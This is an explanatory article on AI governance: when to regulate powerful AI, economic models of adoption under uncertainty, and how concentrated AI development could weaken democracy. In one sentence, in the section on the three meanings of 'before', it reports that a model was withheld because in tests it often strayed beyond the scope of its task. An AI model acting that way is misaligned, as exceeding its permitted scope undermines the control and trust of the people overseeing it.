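# Governing powerful AI in time, and whether concentrated development threatens democracy

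## The two claims and the terms they use

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most disputes in the field are about specifics, such as which tests a model should pass or who pays when it causes harm. Two broader claims underlie many of these disputes, and people who hold one often hold the other. The timing claim is that governments must set rules for powerful AI before economies, public offices and daily habits depend on it, because by then the technology will be too hard to change. The concentration claim is that development by a few firms weakens the democratic institutions that would have to write the rules.

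Supporters of the timing claim would argue that while few people use a technology, a government can forbid a feature or require a test with little disruption to anyone. Once hospitals, banks and ministries have rebuilt their work around the technology, the same rule does real damage to people who did nothing wrong, and they will oppose it, often with good reason. This later state is called entrenchment, which means that so many people, firms and institutions depend on a technology that changing it is slow and disruptive. Entrenchment can be harmless, as with the electricity grid, which hardly anyone wants to remove. The worry is that a society also keeps whatever faults the technology had when it spread. The argument faces an old difficulty called the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody yet knows which faults to correct when change is still easy.

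The concentration claim starts from the cost of making a frontier model, which is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. Making one takes vast amounts of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and few companies can afford it. Concentrated development means that a few firms control the chips, compute, models or users that AI depends on, though not necessarily all four. People who make the claim fear that such firms gain so much money, expertise and reach that legislators can no longer refuse them much. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, complicate both claims. They spread control over models, but not over the compute needed to run them at scale, and no government can recall the files once thousands of people have copied them.

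The two claims are connected because a technology can change the people who would govern it. Firms that profit from AI acquire both the means and the motive to shape the rules. Voters may form their opinions with the help of chatbots whose makers the rules would bind. Officials may come to use the same products to draft documents and make decisions, which would give them their own reasons not to restrict them. Social norms, the shared expectations about how people ought to behave, can also change without any law. For example, people may change their views on whether a teacher may mark essays with a chatbot or a minister may read out a speech that one wrote. If both claims are true, delay makes the technology harder to change and institutions less able to change it.

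But one claim can be true without the other. A technology can become entrenched with no dominant firm behind it, and a handful of firms may be easier to regulate than thousands. The concentration claim also gives some reason to be wary of regulating in haste, because if AI companies already have strong political influence, early rules may be the ones they want, and those rules could become entrenched too.

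### The "We Must Act Now" statement

The most prominent recent version of the timing claim is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a four-sentence statement that a group of economists released on 13 July. The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

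Four economists organised it: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. More than 200 people signed initially, including 16 Nobel laureates by the lab's count and 15 according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Two days later there were close to 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Signatories from AI companies included OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March.

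In the lab's release, Korinek argued that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. He said nobody can improvise institutions in the middle of such a change, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". His argument assumes that the economic change will be that fast and that societies cannot learn to adapt faster than they used to. The four-sentence statement has no room for evidence on either assumption. The list of names shows that many economists take both assumptions seriously, which is some support for them, though Axios attributed the breadth of the agreement to the statement's tight and vague wording.

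The statement is also about the economy, and concentration comes up only in the comments accompanying it. Agrawal warned in the release that AI might severely concentrate wealth, depending on how societies redesign their political and economic systems now. In Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, asked for "collective, democratic choices" in place of market forces.

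Several economists thought the call to act early was a mistake. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Noah Smith (2026) explained in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that he declined to sign the call because he could not tell which policies his name would end up supporting. He also thinks steering is nearly impossible, since inventors cannot know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more useful. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hiring of radiologists then boomed. Smith added that employment rates for young adults had barely changed since before ChatGPT. He concluded that doing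 nothing about AI's effects on the economy might be right, but he wanted action on the security threat from AI.

The employment evidence is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson's dashboard uses records from the payroll company ADP and covers 4.6 million workers. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its main finding, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year while the labour market as a whole looks calm. The averages Smith used could easily hide a loss of that kind. But the finding doesn't settle what a government should do about it, and on that question Smith's real opponent is the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement before he signed it. Acemoglu sees steering as the whole point, because he regards the companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence as effectively a plan to push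 people out of meaningful work.

Andrew McAfee (2026), a friend and long-time co-author of Brynjolfsson, was gentler in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He objected to what he calls upstream governance, meaning building guardrails and institutions for effects that nobody has yet seen, because the effects might turn out small, existing institutions might cope, or the new rules might be bad. He rewrote the letter's ending so that leaders would build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". McAfee also wants to prepare, but he would prepare the ability to react and leave most of the rules for later. That plan works if governments can react quickly and are free to do so, which people who hold the concentration claim doubt.

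James Görgen, an adviser at Brazil's development and industry ministry, made a different complaint in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). He accepted the urgency but faulted the statement for not assigning duties to anyone. It contains calls for guardrails and institutions, but no indication of who pays for the guardrails or who controls the institutions. He also found the company executives' signatures ambiguous, because the executives may understand the danger best or may be handing the problem to governments while they race on.

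He also objected to the singular phrase "our economy". He argued that a handful of companies from two countries hold the computing infrastructure, the frontier models and the revenue, while job losses will be global and will fall hardest on countries that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Most of the signatories belong to American and European institutions. In the same week, at a conference in Shanghai, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization.

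Görgen's sharpest point concerns the tension between governing AI quickly and avoiding concentrated power. Over five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a design for AI oversight. The economists had asked for institutions without naming any, and the companies proposed ones that were, in his words, "pre-designed by the regulated". His article is an opinion piece, and a company can propose a sound rule. Still, anyone who wants rules soon has to consider that the companies already had drafts ready.

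### Three meanings of "before"

People who say that rules must come "before it is too late" may mean one of three moments. The first is before a capability exists, when the available tools are limits on research and training. The second is before wide release, when a government can still require tests or refuse permission. The third is before people depend on a system, when it is on the market but schools, firms and offices could give it up without much difficulty. Someone can think it is too late in one sense and early in another, so it helps to ask whether it is too late separately for each kind of system.

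Ordinary chatbots are already available to almost everyone. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a table of OpenAI's announcements in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to results from Google's parent company cited in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals are not comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app once in four weeks, and they can't be added together, because many people use both. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News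 in Data, calculates that Facebook needed eight and a half years to reach a billion. These figures support Korinek's view of how fast AI spreads. They give weaker support to his view of how fast the economy will change, since people can take up a chatbot long before their employers reorganise anything around it.

It is harder to tell whether people already depend on chatbots. User counts measure reach, and they include occasional users who would not miss the product. Payment is a somewhat better sign of dependence, and ChatGPT has about one paying customer for every twelve weekly users. The use of AI inside other companies' software is a better sign still, because a firm that has built a model into its product must rebuild the product to remove it. Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a minute through that channel in the third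 quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year before. Entrenchment therefore seems to be under way, and further along among firms than among casual users, but none of these figures measures how hard it would be to stop using AI. People can also depend on chatbots without depending on one supplier. In the first half of 2026, Americans moved a good part of their questions from ChatGPT to its rivals.

Agents that act without a prompt are at an earlier stage. OpenAI introduced its version, called dots, in September 2026. Each dot runs continuously, watches a user's email and calendar, and browses the web on its own cloud computer. With permission it can sign in to the user's accounts, and in the United States it can pay for purchases that the user confirms. By 2 December OpenAI had extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide and had switched them on by default for large corporate customers.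 Wide release has begun, but few people can have come to depend on a product three months old, so a legislator concerned about dependence could still regulate it with little disruption.

Some models exist but are not available to the public. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, it limited access at first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Its chief executive called the model the company's strongest frontier model. Mesazhi's Albanian-language article *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model too often strayed outside the scope of its task in tests. It is too late to govern the invention of such models, but their release can still be governed. All three moments are still ahead for the "radically more powerful" systems the economists have in mind.

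But they may be closer together than they were for ChatGPT. In 2022 OpenAI had to find its users one by one. A company that now has a billion users can put a new model into the same app in a day, so the interval between release and wide use, in which a government might watch and correct, could become very short. Price slows this down somewhat. Google offers consumers its Gemini 4 Argon model only on paid plans, and since 9 October free accounts have had only the lightweight Flash-Lite model, so far fewer than a billion of the app's users have Google's best model.

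### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Korinek, Cochrane and Smith each drew a different lesson from the steam engine. Korinek's was that societies once had time to adapt, Cochrane's that nobody needed to steer the change, and Smith's that nobody could have foreseen the engine's uses. One old case can hardly settle the two claims, but several other kinds of evidence bear on them, each with different limits on what it can show.

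- Theory can show what follows from given assumptions, for instance when waiting is worth its cost, but not whether the assumptions are true of AI.
- History can show what happened when governments regulated a technology early or late, in a small number of cases that differ from AI and from one another.
- Measurement can show how much compute, money or use each firm has, provided that people agree on what to count; Lichtenberg describes five measures of jobs' exposure to AI that disagree most about the very jobs that seem most at risk.
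- Natural experiments, which use an accident of timing or geography in place of random assignment, can show what a technology did to real voters over years, though so far mainly for older technologies such as television.
- Randomised experiments can show that a particular feed or chatbot caused a change in the people who used it, usually over minutes or weeks, and cannot assign a whole country to live under concentrated development.
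- Surveys can show what people say they do, believe and think acceptable, which makes them the most direct evidence on social norms and a poor guide to causes.

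## Theories of when to regulate a new technology

### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual starting point for the timing claim is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge held that to avoid a technology's harms, a society must know what they are while it can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. Early on, a government can change the technology but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later these problems were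 obvious, but cars had become slow and expensive to change. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence, meaning that other technologies develop around the first one and have to be changed along with it.

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help, because people choosing a new technology cannot list its possible outcomes and so cannot assign probabilities to them. He recommended that a society expect mistakes and prefer decisions whose errors it can discover quickly and undo easily, a property he called corrigibility.

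Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which contains fairly detailed advice. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options alive, to choose options with low fixed costs when nobody can estimate the cost of undoing them, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones, although small units give up economies of scale. Nuclear power stations take years to build and need specialised infrastructure, so abandoning them may be ruinous if the decision to build them was wrong, even though they may be cheap to run if it was right. Collingridge also warned of a "hedging circle", in which energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust and use it, and the growth then seems to prove the planners right.

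Frontier AI does well on some of these tests and badly on others. A company can withdraw or replace a model within a day, which nobody can do with a power station. But data centres are large, specialised and expensive, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A firm that has rebuilt its work around a model will also need far longer to undo the change.

Croy's main objection is that nobody can follow Collingridge's advice when it should apply. To choose the more correctable of two technologies, a planner has to estimate what monitoring and repair will cost. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody foresaw. The planner also has to decide how much to spend on correctability, and that depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible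 route may be reasonable.

This is a serious problem for corrigibility as a general rule, but less so for Croy's weaker version, that at least some of the technologies under development should be easy to correct. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Similarly, nobody can foresee everything that AI agents will do to office work, but governments already know a good deal about fraud, privacy and faulty software, so they have less reason to plead ignorance about harms of that kind.

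Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it, but Genus and Stirling find that he did not explain how to identify them or how they would get their way against powerful interests. The claim that concentrated AI development threatens democracy is largely about these two omissions.

### Path dependence and whether it lasts

Economists explain why technologies become hard to change through path dependence, the tendency of early, sometimes accidental, choices to determine which options remain practical later. In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur described how this can happen when two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience. Economists call this effect of adoption on usefulness increasing returns to adoption.

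Suppose that half the buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, that the other half have the opposite tastes, and that each earlier sale adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all buy their favourite. If A happens to get more than 20 sales ahead, even the buyers who like B will choose A, and B never recovers. The winner may not be the technology that would have been better with equal investment.

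A well-known example of path dependence is the nuclear reactor, which Robin Cowan studied in 1990 and Gans (2024) discusses in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. Reactors that used heavy water initially had lower running costs than those that used ordinary "light" water, and they were probably safer. But the designers of nuclear submarines chose light water, and private companies followed them for civilian power stations. Light-water reactors then improved while other designs lagged, and only Canada kept using heavy water. When the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 drew attention to safety, no alternative had been developed enough to switch to, and the building of new reactors stopped. The military made the choice that set this path, so an early government decision can cause path dependence as easily as a market accident can, which should worry people who want governments to decide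 early.

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, replied in the 1990s that lasting lock-in to a bad technology is rare. They had already disputed the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard. They accepted that people often regret a choice once they know more, but argued that this doesn't show a market failed if nobody could have known better at the time. They counted a case as market failure only if people could have known that a better option existed and could have switched for less than the switch was worth. They expected such cases to be rare because anyone who spots one can make money from it. For example, the owner of the better technology can offer discounts, lend it out or pay for the switch.

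By Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, anyone who predicts that AI's faults will last ought to explain why nobody would profit from fixing them. Sometimes there is a good explanation, which is that the harm falls on people other than the buyers. A company has little to gain by selling a chatbot that does less damage to elections if its customers are happy with the present one. Liebowitz and Margolis also excuse regret that nobody could have avoided, but this is what worried Collingridge, because a harmful technology is just as hard to get rid of when the original choice was blameless. Such lock-in isn't permanent, though. Governments eventually forced industry to give up leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, even though the substitutes cost more at the time.

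### A model in which time brings knowledge

Collingridge and Arthur explain why delay can be harmful but not how long a government should wait. Acemoglu, the economist who helped revise the *We Must Act Now* statement, and his MIT colleague Todd Lensman offer a formal answer in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and they call the discovery of such uses a disaster. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot go back to the old one.

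A planner who cares about total output minus damage decides when each sector should switch. She doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes her more confident that it isn't. For each sector she compares the extra output it would gain this year with the chance that a disaster arrives this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. Rearranging that comparison gives a threshold, L, and a sector should adopt the technology only if its damage is below L:

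(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the highest damage at which adoption is still worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as a multiple of the new technology's productivity, so a damage of 1 means that after a disaster the technology destroys as much each year as it would ordinarily produce.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sectors, with 1 as the neutral value.
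- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future output.
- gN and gO are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies' productivity.
- q is the logarithm of the new technology's productivity divided by the old one's, so e^(−q) is the old technology's productivity as a share of the new one's.
- μ is the planner's current probability that a disaster will ever happen.
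- λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back after a disaster.

The term α − e^(−q) is this year's gain from switching. The product μλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster. The last term is the lifetime value of the old technology, which a stuck sector loses. The left-hand side accounts for the lifetime damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

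In their main illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 0.04, λ at 0.05, α at 1 and gO at 0.02. They take gN, 0.026, from the low end of a McKinsey forecast. They set the initial μ at 0.2, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. Damages are spread evenly across sectors between 1 and 5, and the two technologies start out equally productive.

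After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.084, and the new technology is about 13% more productive than the old one, so this year's gain is about 0.113. If η is 0.5, the yearly chance of getting stuck is about 0.0021. Dividing the gain by that chance gives roughly 53.7, and subtracting 44.3 for the old technology leaves 9.4. Multiplying by ρ − gN, which is 0.014, gives 0.13, and adding 1 gives an L of 1.13. Damages range from 1 to 5, so only about 3% of sectors should have adopted the technology. If η is 0.1, the same steps give an L of 4.14, and about 78% of sectors should have adopted it. The first sectors should switch after about 18 years if η is 0.5 and after about 6 years if it is 0.1.

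A fivefold change in η, the chance of getting stuck, therefore makes the difference between a near-ban and near-universal use. Nobody has measured that chance for AI, and it surely differs between, say, translation software and a welfare system that runs on AI. The model is more useful for showing how much η matters than for the dates it gives.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster progress can call for slower adoption. With η at 0.5 and gN at 0.026, about 78% of sectors should have adopted the technology after 40 years, but if gN rises to 0.038, the share falls to about 30%. One reason is that they assume damage grows with the technology's power, so the damage in a stuck sector increases each year. The present value of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage when gN is 0.026, and 500 times when it is 0.038. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's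 benefits in the distant future, so the planner loses little by starting a few years late. However, a faster technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, which favours earlier adoption and can outweigh the other two effects for a while. After 20 years, the faster technology should be in use in about 5% of sectors, compared with 3% for the slower one.

The result is fragile in some respects. It requires damage to be both large and proportional to the technology's power, conditions that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state in the abstract of the journal version, published a year later. They also acknowledge that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. The mathematics works only while gN stays below ρ, so the model cannot handle the explosive growth that some AI executives predict. The multiple of 500 is so large because gN, at 0.038, is already very close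 to ρ, at 0.04.

Firms in the model adopt the technology earlier than the planner would, because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one illustration a firm counts the square root of the social damage, so it expects to lose 2 where society would lose 4. With η at 0.5, firms would have adopted the technology in about 92% of sectors by year 30, while the planner would want about 29%. A tax that charged each sector for the damage its firms ignore would close the gap, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. A uniform tax is easier, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which may make money for social media companies while doing disastrous harm to democracy. They suggest a cruder policy of keeping the technology out of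 the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough and leaving everyone else free to use it. This supports early rules about particular uses, but not a general pause.

### Learning about harm only by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this lab learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and doubts that it suits AI. He accepts that laboratories can find many direct faults, as they do with drugs, but argues that many of the feared harms depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone has it. If harm comes to light only through real adoption, the planner learns nothing about it by waiting.

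Gans builds this into the rule by which the planner revises her beliefs. Let μ be the initial probability that the technology is harmful and x the share of the economy that adopts it in the first period. If it is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability x. If no harm appears, the new probability is

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)].

With a prior of 0.2 and no adoption, the belief stays at 0.2 however long the planner waits. If there is no sign of harm, it falls to 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11, with half adoption and to zero with full adoption.

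The planner's best choice then depends on whether she can reverse the adoption. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each, and that the planner gives the second period 90% of the weight of the first. If she puts the chance of harm at 0.26, she expects damage of 1.04 and so a small loss, and she would never adopt the technology if she couldn't learn more about it. If she can learn by using it and can undo her decision, she should adopt it everywhere immediately, accepting the small expected loss to find out whether to continue. If she can't undo the decision, she should still try it, but in only about 47% of the economy.

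A slightly more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 0.2, would adopt the technology everywhere if she had nothing to learn. When adoption is permanent and she can learn from it, she should limit adoption to about 69%. Permanence therefore makes the optimist more cautious, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The pessimist adopts more because she needs to learn, but under lab learning she has no such reason to experiment.

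Gans's rule goes too far in making scale the only source of knowledge, although he is right that no laboratory can reproduce a whole society's reaction to a technology. A careful trial with a few thousand people may reveal more than uncontrolled use by millions, which has no comparison group. The rule also assumes that harm comes to light within one period. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, full adoption will look safe until then. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning and say they left this out for simplicity. Harms from AI probably include some that wide use would reveal quickly and some that it would not, so the two models are more useful as guides to different harms than as rivals.

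Learning by using also affects which kind of rule is best. In his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans considers two competing designs for a new technology. After some use, a regulator may discover that one design is harmful but remain unsure about the other. Gans compares four responses and finds that a ban on further research does worst and a ban on use does better. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and legal liability for harm does at least as well as a tax.

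A research ban fails because people go on using the existing, harmful version. A ban on use stops them, but it also removes any reason to improve the design, and a better version might do enough good to outweigh the harm. A tax equal to the harm leaves that possibility open, but the regulator can impose it only on the design that everyone knows is harmful, so users of the other design ignore its risk. Under liability, they know they will have to pay if harm emerges, so they consider dangers that nobody has yet confirmed.

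Gans states the limits of this result. A firm cannot pay more than it has, so liability deters too little when the damage is larger than the firm's gains. If the harm exceeds the benefits of even the improved design, the case for bans becomes stronger. Liability also needs a victim who can show who caused the damage. That is feasible when a faulty model ruins a company's records, but much less so when millions of chatbot conversations gradually shift public opinion. Courts apply liability after the harm, but firms will change their behavior beforehand only if they know they will be liable, so a government that prefers liability to bans still has to pass the law early.

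In the same paper's model, it is sometimes better to put more research into the leading design even after its harms are known, because a large enough improvement can make it worth its harms, while the alternative may have hidden harms of its own. This complicates the popular proposal, which Gans made in his earlier paper on adoption, to counter path dependence by funding neglected alternatives so that society has another option if the leading design disappoints. Whether the later result applies to AI depends on whether more capable systems are also more dangerous. In Gans's main model, harm stays constant as the design improves. If harm grows with capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, improving a harmful design never makes it worth its harms.

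### The race against a growing industry

These economists all assume a planner who acts for the public and whose decisions take effect. *Regulating AI* (2025), by Steven Callander of Stanford's business school, drops that assumption. Callander agrees with Gans that regulators learn mostly by watching a technology in use. But as its use grows, the industry behind it also grows and becomes a stronger interest group. By the time a regulator knows which rule is right, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander describes this as a race between the policymaker's learning and the industry's political growth.

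Callander argues that an industry's political strength depends not only on its money but also on the number of votes among its workers and suppliers, the public's sympathy for it, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections. He relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who held that organised groups influence policy more than broad public opinion does. Politicians can easily ignore voters who mildly dislike a technology but would never change their vote over it.

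Callander adds a second reason why a society might be unable to go back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, η is a fixed number that describes the technology. In Callander's, the ability to reverse course depends on politics and declines as adoption rises. A technology may be easy to switch off but politically impossible to restrict. This makes Gans's case for bold experiments look weaker. Half adoption with no sign of harm reassures the planner, but if it also produces an industry that can block any new law, she must treat the experiment as permanent from the start.

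Callander also finds a political form of path dependence. The first firms in a market gain influence first, and can use it to lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Newcomers who expect this will copy that approach to avoid standards that put them at a disadvantage, and better ideas may go untried. Lock-in through lobbying lacks the benefit that Arthur describes, where a leading technology becomes more useful as it spreads.

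Callander sketches two solutions. A legislature could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, and state clearly which agency is in charge so that companies can't seek out a friendlier one. He acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency. The other solution is to shape the industry so that economic power is harder to convert into political power, for example by keeping the firms with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular products. Rival firms might then also oppose one another in politics, and reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby.

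Under the first proposal, regulating early means deciding who will make the rules, which a legislature can do while it still knows little about what the rules should be. An agency with clear authority would also give governments some of the ability to respond quickly that Andrew McAfee asked for.

Callander's chapter makes its argument in prose, without equations or estimates of how fast the industry gains influence or regulators learn, yet its conclusion depends on which is faster. The chapter also barely discusses the opponents a growing industry creates. Workers who lose jobs and businesses that lose customers may organise too, and a visible disaster can turn an issue that voters ignored into one that decides their vote. Only the political record of AI companies can show whether they are gaining influence faster than regulators are learning.

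### How much evidence to wait for

Outside economics, the same disagreement is about how much a government should know about a harm before it makes rules against it. In 2025 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and a large group of co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence. They wanted governments to help produce that evidence instead of waiting for it. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

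In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the slogan. They also value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, especially new or hard-to-study ones. They add that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have demanded more evidence to delay regulation. If evidence is scarce partly because companies hold it, requiring evidence before regulating rewards them for withholding it.

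The two groups still largely agree on what to do now. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks, and both programmes emphasise disclosure and outside scrutiny. In the models' terms, such rules let a planner learn more from each year of waiting or each unit of use. They also impose little burden if they turn out to be unnecessary, a feature Collingridge favoured. The groups disagree mainly about harms for which the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Demanding strong evidence means accepting the risk of such harms, but dropping the demand would let any sufficiently frightening speculation justify a ban. Neither Gans's model nor Acemoglu and Lensman's resolves this question, because in both the planner starts with a probability of harm.

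Another school would rather prepare for harms than predict them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still left people in control. They expect organisations to take decades to absorb AI, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. They recommend building resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures useful in many possible futures, such as better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

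Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked with Bommasani, who led the *Science* article that Narayanan co-authored. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected. In their view, existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.

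If they are right about the pace, Collingridge's dilemma is less severe for AI than it looks, because there will be years when the effects are visible but firms have not yet reorganised around the technology. Resilience can also help if they are wrong about the pace. The chance of getting stuck with a technology matters a great deal in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and a hospital lowers that chance by keeping staff who can work without the software. Gans reaches a related result: the more a planner spends on limiting harm, the less she needs to learn about it in advance.

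Resilience helps less against a harm from which nobody recovers, so people who think AI could cause one will want something stronger. Resilience also depends on governments still being able to pay for defences and change the rules after something goes wrong. Callander's race therefore applies to resilience as much as to any other policy, because an industry strong enough to block a restriction may also be able to block these responses.

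## Theories of how concentrated AI development could weaken democracy

Callander explains how any growing industry might outrun its regulators. Writers on AI describe five more specific ways in which development by a few firms could weaken democracy. Here, weakening democracy means reducing citizens' ability to choose a government, remove it and make it respond to them. Writing each theory out as premises and a conclusion shows what must be true for it to hold. Some of the theories depend on concentrated development, but others would apply almost as well with a thousand AI companies, so breaking up the largest firms would not address all of them.

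### Profits that buy political influence

The most familiar argument could equally apply to railways or banks:

1. A few AI companies will earn unusually large profits.
2. Competition will not take those profits away.
3. Companies can turn money into political influence.
4. AI companies will use their influence to protect their profits.

If all this is true, AI policy will follow the companies' wishes more closely than the voters'.

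In *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026), Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor of economics at Stanford, argues that technology creates market power, the ability to keep prices well above costs, and that competition between technologies does not remove it. Textbook economics, by contrast, suggests that rivals will compete large profits away. In his account, a rival with a better invention may take over the market, but the rival then has the market power. Kurz thinks that permanent private power of this kind produces political inequality and so drives democracy's decline. He does not want to abolish capitalism, and *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*, a New Books Network interview with him, contrasts his proposals with both radical libertarianism and socialist ownership.

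If Kurz is right, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may overtake one another every few months and still keep their market power as a group. Large profits also look more plausible than they did a year ago. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, with positive adjusted operating income. However, adjusted income can leave out large costs, and open-weight models, which are not far behind the frontier, limit what anyone can charge for older capabilities.

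The weakest step in the argument is from money to influence, because rich companies often want different things. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve itself. Sacks believes Amodei is frightening the government into strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. Whoever is right, companies this divided will spend some of their money opposing one another. But they may still agree about taxes, and on subjects that few voters follow, a modest amount of money may be enough to influence policy.

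### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A firm can also have influence without spending anything on politics. Structural power is the influence that a firm has because a government depends on it, without any lobbying. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business in general has a privileged position of this kind, since governments need companies to invest and employ people. The version for AI is more specific:

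1. Governments will need frontier AI for public services, economic growth and defence.
2. Only a few firms can supply it.
3. Replacing a supplier takes years.
4. Officials avoid rules that might lead an essential supplier to slow down, raise its prices or leave.

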